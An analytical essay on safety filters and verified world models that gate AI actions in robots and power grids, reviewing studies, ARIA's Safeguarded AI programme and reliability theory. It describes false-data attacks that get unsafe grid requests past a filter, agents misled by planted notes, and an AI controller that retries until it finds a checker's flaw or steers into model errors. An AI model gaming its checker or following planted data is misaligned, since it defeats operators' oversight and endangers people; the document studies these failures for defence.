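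In *TwinGridShield*, Rafy (2026) measured how such a filter performs when its model is wrong. The filter checks commands to open a line, change a generator's output or disconnect customers. It uses a DC power flow, a simplified calculation that includes active power and the network's layout. Before releasing a command, it checks that the network stays connected, that no line or generator exceeds its limit, and that not too many customers lose power.

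On a standard test grid with 14 nodes, a random generator stood in for the language model and proposed 421 unsafe commands in 500 simulated attacks. The filter released none of them. Rafy points out that the filter's power-flow model also determined which commands counted as unsafe, so this result confirms only that the program follows its own rule. He therefore tested the filter with wrong data. When the load data were off by up to 20%, it accepted 5.6% of unsafe commands. When the lines' real ratings were 20% below those in the model, it accepted 30.1%. For example, if a line is rated at 100 MW in the model but its real rating is 80 MW, a command that puts 90 MW on the line passes the check and overloads it by an eighth.

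These tests changed values already in the model. The DC calculation leaves out voltage changes and reactive power, so it could not have represented the main danger in the Iberian blackout. A DC check would probably have approved the line reconnections that raised the voltage before the blackout, because they reduced the load on each line.

A full AC power flow includes voltage and reactive power but describes a steady state, so it leaves out oscillations, the order in which relays trip, and a wind turbine that disconnects after its third voltage dip. Rafy's filter also tests one action against one snapshot of the grid, so it does not check whether a series of individually acceptable actions could be dangerous together.

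### When the agent and the filter share the same data

A filter offers little protection against false data if it relies on the same data as the agent. In *Agreement Is Not Assurance*, Xia (2026) studied an agent that requests permission for solar plants on a local network to export more power. The filter simulates the request with an AC power flow and approves it if the voltage stays below 1.05 times its nominal value. The agent and the filter both use the same estimate of the grid's current state, which depends heavily on the solar plants' reports.

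Estimation software normally finds false measurements by comparing them with others, but local networks have few measurements to compare. In Xia's simulated network, changing a typical plant's reported output by 100 kW moves the estimate by about 99 kW, leaving a discrepancy of only about 1 kW. An attacker who controls the plants' reports can therefore shift the estimate without triggering the test for bad data.

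Suppose the real voltage is 1.042 and the request would raise it by 0.012, to 1.054. False reports lower the filter's estimate to 1.030, so it predicts 1.042 and approves the request. Xia's alternative takes the voltage from customers' electricity meters, which the attacker does not control, and adds the predicted rise. This gives 1.054, so the request is rejected.

Under this attack, the ordinary filter approved 95% of unsafe requests and the filter with independent meters approved 3.1%. The filter with independent meters also rejected 22% of safe requests, all of them within 1% of the limit. Checking requests directly against the meter readings worked better than feeding the readings into the state estimate. When Xia adjusted both methods to reject equally many safe requests, the direct check approved 8% of unsafe requests and the estimate-based filter approved 32%. Attacks designed specifically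 against each method raised these figures to 20% for the direct check and 78% for the estimate-based filter.

The filter may predict too small a voltage rise if the records give the wrong connection for a solar plant or the wrong resistance for a line. Independent measurements of the present voltage do not correct this error, so Xia adds a test step. The plants first make a quarter or half of the requested change, and the filter compares the measured rise with the predicted one.

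Xia also used Claude models as the agents. The models often compared the estimate with the independent meters without being required to. However, a misleading note in their data or a wrong connection record led them to approve unsafe requests, and the enforced filter blocked nearly all of these. When the agents could call the filter as a tool, they did so in 93% to 100% of episodes. Requiring the call did not reduce violations further, because the remaining violations came from the filter's own mistakes.

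Xia deliberately placed the requests near the voltage limit and assumed an attacker who knows the operator's model and measurements, so the 95% figure does not describe ordinary operation. The test's design is more important than the exact figure because the simulated "real" grid was separate from the filter's model, so the two could differ in the network's layout as well as its numbers.

### Where each filter gets its information

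Of the filters in the table, only Xia's underwent systematic tests in which the model and the real system had different structures.

| Filter | Rules | Predicates or equations | Current state | Hazard absent from the model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety chip, Yang and colleagues | English constraints, translated and expert-checked | fixed vocabulary, such as "is open" | simulator's true state; stored map for the real robot | no |
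| RoboGuard, Ravichandran and colleagues | designer's text, translated during operation | robot commands applied to places and objects | scene graph | one physical example, with a person the robot detected later |
| AgentSpec household test | written by hand from the benchmark | program code and lists | request and action history | no |
| Ontology filter, Wu and colleagues | drafted from documents, expert-approved | formal vocabulary of objects and properties | correct scene description in the main test | an omitted object, in a small test |
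| Route expansion, Das and colleagues | set by hand or generated by RoboGuard | commands expanded into routes | fixed scene graph | no, only absent from the plan |
| Puzzle-world shields, Pranger and Könighofer | user's formula and risk limit | states of a probabilistic model | user's translation function | no, the model came from the test world |
| DC power-flow filter, Rafy | operating limits | active-power equations | simulated grid state | no, only wrong loads and ratings |
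| Independent-meter filter, Xia | voltage limits | AC power-flow equations | state estimate and independent meters | yes, including a wrong network layout |

Robot researchers could run a comparable test with little effort. They could delete one in ten people from the filter's scene graph, leave them in the simulator, and count how often the robot drives into them. The result would show how much protection remains when detection is imperfect, and whether the robot's other safety systems compensate.

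### Making a model report where it does not apply

Zheng and colleagues proposed in 2026 that learned components report their own gaps. These components would build descriptions and suggest plans, but a Simplex-style layer below them would control the machine. A perception component would send the word "pedestrian" along with the evidence, the time and place for which the statement holds, a measure of uncertainty, and the conditions under which the component is reliable. If those conditions fail, it would have to report "unknown" or "degraded" so that the layer below can respond. The proposal is a research agenda and doesn't yet have test results of its own.

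*Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way for a machine to use such reports, though this too is still a concept. Before acting, the machine would check whether its observations are recent, whether its model applies, whether evidence supports the estimated risk, and whether a backup action is feasible. If a check fails, it could change its plan, gather more information, wait or give up. For example, a car whose view is blocked at a left turn could creep forward until it can see the crossing.

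In the warehouse, the mapping software could record which parts of the floor the camera has viewed, and when. The space behind the pallet would then be marked "unseen" instead of empty, and the robot could slow down at hidden corners instead of stopping at each one. At 1 m/s, with the dry-floor brakes from the earlier example, it needs 0.3 m to stop. Slowing down would probably protect the mechanic even though the graph does not contain him.

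A record of unseen space works because the designer knows that people can be hidden. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that better calibration cannot recover a hazard that the model does not represent. Suppose solvent vapour has filled the workshop and a spark from the robot's motor could ignite it. If the camera had viewed every corner, the software would report the area as fully observed and empty.

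## Whether a verified world model can make AI actions safe

A filter whose model omits solvent vapour will let the robot into the workshop even if its code is correct. Engineers could rely less on such filters or demand far more of the model. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) argues for the second approach, in which developers of dangerous AI systems use an explicit world model to prove that the risk stays below a stated limit.

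### World model, specification and verifier

The world model describes mathematically how an AI system's outputs affect its surroundings. The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, such as a limit on the yearly chance that a robot injures someone. The verifier produces a proof that the AI system meets the specification in the world model, or at least a reliable bound on the chance that it won't. A gatekeeper is software that releases an AI system's actions only if they have such a guarantee. As in other forms of runtime assurance, nobody has to understand how the AI system works inside.

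The world model can be incomplete as long as it covers every effect that matters to the specification, and it should overstate the harm where possible. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can write a model of human behaviour that is both accurate and understandable, so they suggest listing everything a person might do and proving safety for each possibility. A warehouse model could assume that someone may step out of any unseen space at up to 2 m/s. A robot moving at 1 m/s on a dry floor needs 0.4 s and 0.3 m to stop, and the person could move 0.8 m in that time. These distances add up to 1.1 m, so the gatekeeper would make the robot slow down before it came that close to a hidden corner.

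The case for proofs rests partly on the weakness of testing. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, and users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. Dalrymple and colleagues also point to bridges. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, compared with fewer than 0.4% per decade after engineers understood the theory better. (Engineers learned some of that theory by studying the collapses.)

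Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, two of the paper's co-authors, had made a more ambitious proposal in 2023. They wanted proofs to cover the hardware too, because attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physical properties of the chips. Simple sensors, memory and processors would each come with a proof, and engineers would combine them into larger systems whose proofs build on those of the parts. Early products could include AI chips that work only in a permitted location and DNA synthesizers that cannot make certain pathogens. In a talk, *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark gives what he calls a toy example of replacing a neural network with ordinary code. Software extracted the algorithm that a small network had learned for adding numbers and rewrote it as code, which the researchers proved correct for all numbers.

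### ARIA's change of course

The largest test of these ideas was to be Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at the British research agency ARIA. Dalrymple initially led the programme, which set out in 2024 to show that AI could control physical systems under mathematical guarantees, and to build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only through gatekeepers.

The programme has since moved away from both aims. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) says the agency stopped selecting a team to develop specialised machine learning because it expected ordinary frontier models to gain the necessary abilities anyway. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* reports that the agency also cancelled a second round of projects on physical systems and turned to cybersecurity, while letting the first-round projects finish. The new programme director, Ammann, writes in *Safeguarded AI* that timely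 international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. Her May 2026 plan moves £18 million from machine learning to tools for writing models and checking proofs. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists cybersecurity as the area open for new funding. The programme ends in 2027.

ARIA changed course because AI was advancing faster than expected and software projects produce results sooner, so the change is not evidence that gatekeepers fail on physical machines. But the programme will now provide less evidence about robots and power grids than originally planned.

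Software is also easier to verify because a program is already a formal object, so a proof can be about the program itself instead of a description of it. Ammann cites an American military research programme in which verified components withstood sustained attacks by testers on real vehicles, including a crewed helicopter. This is good evidence that verified software resists hackers, but not that it prevents physical accidents, such as the helicopter hitting a power line.

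### The critics' case and the replies

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) argues that engineers can prove things about symbols but not about the physical world. His example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used formal verification to rule out design errors in part of its landing computer, but they had no proof that the rover would land safely. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes roughly a fifth of the risk to software. If verification eliminated all the software risk, about 40% of missions would still fail.

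Dickson's other examples come from biology. To prove that a DNA sequence is harmless, a verifier might need to predict its effects on a human body over several years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Getting data on the body's starting state would also be a problem, since a map of a millionth of a human brain took up 1.4 petabytes. Zac Hatfield-Dodds likewise argues in a talk titled *Formal Verification is Overrated* that such proofs are far beyond present biology.

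Defenders can reply that a gatekeeper doesn't need to simulate a body. It could allow only sequences on a list of harmless ones, which would be safe if the list were right but would stop researchers from making anything new. A synthesizer that refuses a list of known pathogens would be more useful, and engineers could plausibly prove that it always checks the list, but a newly designed virus would pass. Dickson's objection is therefore strong against a promise to block everything harmful, but weak if the promise covers only certain known pathogens.

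He also asks how a buyer could know that the physical machine matches the one described in the proof. Supporters of formal methods take this question seriously. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists the match between the verified model and the real system among the criteria for judging a proof, and Ammann treats it as an open problem. The gap can be large, as NERC found when it compared power plants' field settings with their owners' models.

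To the objection that the world is too complex to model, Dalrymple and colleagues give three replies:

- *The guarantee can include uncertainty about the model.* If the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε per step, a policy that is safe in the model stays safe for *n* steps with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Suppose a robot acts once a second and ε is one in a million. The guarantee is then about 92% for a day but only 7% for a month. This is pessimistic, because many model errors do no harm. A designer would also need data to justify the value of ε.
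- *A dangerous AI system would itself need to predict the world well.* If it can carry out complicated plans reliably, they argue, accurate models must be possible. But the system needs to predict only the steps of its own plan, whereas the gatekeeper has to cover every harmful side effect.
- *Every safety method relies on assumptions, and a world model makes them explicit.* This is true, but some methods need fewer assumptions than others. A robot that never exceeds walking pace is less dangerous in a wide range of situations that nobody has modelled.

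The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Dickson mainly attacks the idea of proofs that reduce the chance of failure to zero, and he accepts that formal models can yield useful estimates. Dalrymple and colleagues would accept a bound on the probability of harm. They also want self-driving cars to have monitors that check the world model's assumptions during operation, and a backup system that relies on weaker assumptions.

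### The value of a checker that is possibly perfect

Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues explain in *Modeling the probability of failure on demand* that multiplying the failure rates of a controller and its checker doesn't reliably give the chance that both fail, because the failures may not be independent. A demand that defeats the controller is probably difficult, so the checker is more likely to fail on it as well. If the controller fails on 1 demand in 1,000 and the checker on 1 in 100, they may therefore fail together on more than 1 demand in 100,000.

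Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, justify the multiplication for a checker so simple and well analysed that it may be perfect. They replace the checker's failure rate with the probability that it is imperfect. Perfection is a fixed property of the checker, so it does not depend on how difficult a demand is. Since a perfect checker never fails, they only need to account for an imperfect one, which they assume fails whenever the controller does. If the controller fails on 1 demand in 1,000 and the checker has a 1% chance of being imperfect, the probability that both fail is at most 0.001 × 0.01, or 1 in 100,000.

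The calculation treats both numbers as known. Littlewood and Povyakalo, in *Conservative reasoning about epistemic uncertainty for the probability of failure on demand*, examine what happens when assessors are unsure of them. Suppose the same team wrote both components and was either careful or careless, with equal probability. The numbers are 0.0002 and 0.002 if the team was careful, and 0.0018 and 0.018 if it was careless. The averages are still 0.001 and 0.01, but the average of the products is 1.6 in 100,000.

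A hazard missing from the checker's model matters much more. Suppose the robot meets such a hazard, like the solvent vapour, on 1 demand in 10,000. Each time, the checker approves the action and the controller, which has no gas sensor either, fails. The rate of these failures alone is ten times the calculated limit.

| Situation | Expected joint failures per 100,000 demands |
|---|---|
| Controller without a checker | 100 |
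| Checker with a 1% chance of being imperfect, no hazard missing | at most 1 |
| The same checker, with a hazard missing on 1 demand in 10,000 | up to 11 |
| Chance of imperfection cut to 0.1%, hazard still missing | about 10 |
| Chance of imperfection 1%, missing hazards reduced by 90% | up to 2 |

Improving the proof tenfold barely changes the result, while finding nine-tenths of the missing hazards, weighted by how often they occur, removes most of the remaining failures. Even with hazards missing from its model, the checker prevents almost nine out of ten failures, so it is well worth having.

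This is consistent with the theorem. In *On the reliability of Monitored Systems*, Rushby defines perfect software as software that never fails in operation. He judges failure against the system's critical safety claims because the written specification may be flawed. By that definition, a checker that omits a hazard the robot will meet is certainly imperfect, and the theorem guarantees nothing better than the controller's failure probability of 1 in 1,000. It would be wrong to treat a 1% chance of an error in the proof as the chance that the checker is imperfect.

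The same distinction shows where the theorem suits gatekeepers. Dalrymple and colleagues note that a proof checker can be a few hundred lines long, so it could plausibly be free of errors. A world model of a warehouse or a national grid is far more complex.

### Five accidents and their counterparts in AI filters

The table pairs each kind of departure from a model with a real accident and a similar failure in an AI action filter.

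| Departure | Accident | Counterpart in an AI action filter | Remedy and evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong number | South Australia, 2016: frequency fell twice as fast as load shedding could reliably handle | The filter's data give a line's rating as 100 MW, but it is really 80 MW | A margin based on tests. With a longer prediction horizon, a delivery robot had no violations in 70 interventions. |
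| Missing variable | Iberia, 2025: the load-shedding relays measured frequency, but the main danger was high voltage | A check without voltage approves switching that raises the voltage | Measure the variable and control it automatically. In simulations, fast voltage control prevented all 1,363 early trips. |
| False state estimate | Lufthansa 1829, 2014: two frozen sensors outvoted a working one | The agent and the filter use the same false reports from solar plants | Independent measurements. In a simulated attack, approvals of unsafe requests fell from 95% to 3.1%. |
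| Behaviour of others | Tempe, 2018: the software did not predict that a woman with a bicycle would cross the road | The filter assumes that people stay where the scene graph last placed them | Allow for every move that others could make. The evidence is a shield demonstration with a second drone. |
| Ineffective fallback | San Francisco, 2023: a robotaxi pulled over with a pedestrian underneath | The filter blocks a plan, and the robot stops in an emergency exit | Check the surroundings before using the fallback. The evidence is the reconstruction of this one accident. |

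Some accidents support the case for verified models. A model can overstate what might go wrong with a known component, which is much easier than predicting how it will fail. The designers of the filter on Qantas flight 72 had no experience of repeated spikes, but a conservative model would not have needed it, because it could have let one unit send any value at any time. A verifier searching for a sequence of values that pitches the aircraft down should then have found the flaw.

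The same approach can cover how others behave. If the Uber car's model had allowed any unidentified object to move sideways at walking pace, the car would have had to slow down much earlier, but it would also have slowed for many harmless objects. Uber was already worried about false alarms. A proof does not remove this trade-off, although a verifier could help designers find the least restrictive rule that is still safe.

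The Iberian blackout is a harder case for defenders of verified world models. Widening every range in a frequency model would not have added voltage to it. Grid engineers had models that included voltage, so a broader world model could have included it too. But even after the blackout, the expert panel's static models reproduced only a small part of the voltage rise near Granada. A gatekeeper that relied on those models could have approved the morning's switching with a formally correct proof.

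Fixing false data and ineffective fallbacks depends more on additional information, such as readings from an independent meter or a view underneath the car, than on the quality of the proof. Someone still has to install the extra sensor, even when a verifier can show that it is necessary.

### Models and proofs written by AI

AI could reduce the work of both modelling and proof. In 2024, Dickson expected it to help mainly with proofs, and thought major help with modelling might require superintelligence. AI systems have since become very good at writing machine-checked proofs and can also write large programs. Ammann cites a Claude model that rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit, a job that would have taken human engineers between 2 and 17 weeks. A system with these abilities can draft a detailed world model, so Dickson's estimate now looks too pessimistic for models of engineered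 systems. His doubts about modelling human biology have held up better, because not enough is known about how the body works.

AI can also look for omissions. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using it to criticise specifications and to find where two of them conflict. With access to the turbines' software in South Australia, an AI system could probably have found the hidden limit on voltage dips quickly, then simulated several faults in a row. The obstacle was that nobody had given the operator information about the limit.

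Reasoning alone cannot determine which of several possible worlds the machine is in. Suppose a workshop filled with solvent vapour and a clean one look identical to the robot's camera. An AI system can infer from general knowledge that solvents evaporate and that motors produce sparks, so it can add vapour to the model and recommend a gas sensor. This is valuable because it identifies an omission that nobody had noticed, but the sensor is still needed to find out whether vapour is present. The friction of a floor, the settings inside a solar inverter and the strength of a worn brake must also be measured. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that even a perfect model of physics would still need data about the starting conditions.

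They also propose using many candidate models, each with a probability, instead of one. Ma and colleagues point out that this cannot help if no candidate contains the hazard. A hundred models written by the same AI system from the same documents may all omit the same thing, so they should not count as a hundred independent models.

Ammann expects that as AI produces more of the proofs, trust will come to depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to examine carefully. Her programme plans tools that find hidden assumptions and edge cases, and monitors that compare new observations with the model. These priorities are sensible because, in the arithmetic above, missing hazards cause most of the remaining failures.

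The observation time needed varies enormously between systems. To show with 95% confidence that missing hazards cause failures on fewer than 1 demand in 100,000, an operator needs about 300,000 demands without such a failure. A fleet of 1,000 robots that each make 100 risky decisions a day would reach that number in three days, although rare conditions such as a hard winter might not occur in that time. A grid that has one major disturbance a month would need 25,000 years. Grid operators therefore have to rely on simulations, deliberate tests of individual plants and recordings of smaller disturbances.

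### Controllers that look for unusual actions

All these calculations assume that the controller meets hazards missing from its model at a fixed rate, but an AI controller may change that rate by choosing different actions. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that powerful AI is likely to create unprecedented situations, so designers should assume that conditions will shift. They also invoke Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable when people or machines optimise for it. Neither argument measures how often AI controllers encounter situations outside their models.

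The power line with a rating of 100 MW in the filter's data but a real rating of 80 MW shows how this happens. A conventional controller that always keeps the line below 70 MW will never encounter the error. An AI controller looking for the cheapest plan may load the line to 100 MW, without intending any harm, because the filter permits it and the power is cheap. An optimiser is more likely to choose a dangerous action if an error makes that action look both safe and attractive. If the AI controller meets hazards missing from the model on 1 demand in 1,000 instead of 1 in 10,000, and fails each time, it will fail 100 times per 100,000 demands, as often as the original controller did without a checker.

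Learning from the checker's refusals could also undermine the Littlewood–Rushby calculation, which assumes that the controller fails equally often whether or not the checker is perfect. A controller that keeps trying until the checker approves something will find no unsafe action that gets past a perfect checker, but it may find the flaw in an imperfect one and fail on 1 demand in 100 instead of 1 in 1,000. If the checker has a 1% chance of being flawed, the upper limit on the chance of failure per demand then rises from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000.

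A capable AI controller may notice dangers that its filter's model omits. In Xia's grid experiments, Claude models often compared the shared estimate with independent meters without being required to. A controller that refused to enter a workshop because of a solvent warning sign would make up for a filter whose model omits solvents. The accidents in aircraft, cars and grids also show that conventional software and human operators often face conditions their models don't cover.

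Engineers could cheaply test whether an AI controller runs into hazards missing from the filter's model more often than a conventional controller does. They could run both on the same simulated grid, behind the same filter, include hazards that the model lacks, and count how often each controller runs into them. If the AI controller did worse, designers could restrict it to actions close to those already tried on the real system, and widen the range as measurements confirm the model. This would rule out some of the unusual solutions that make AI controllers useful.
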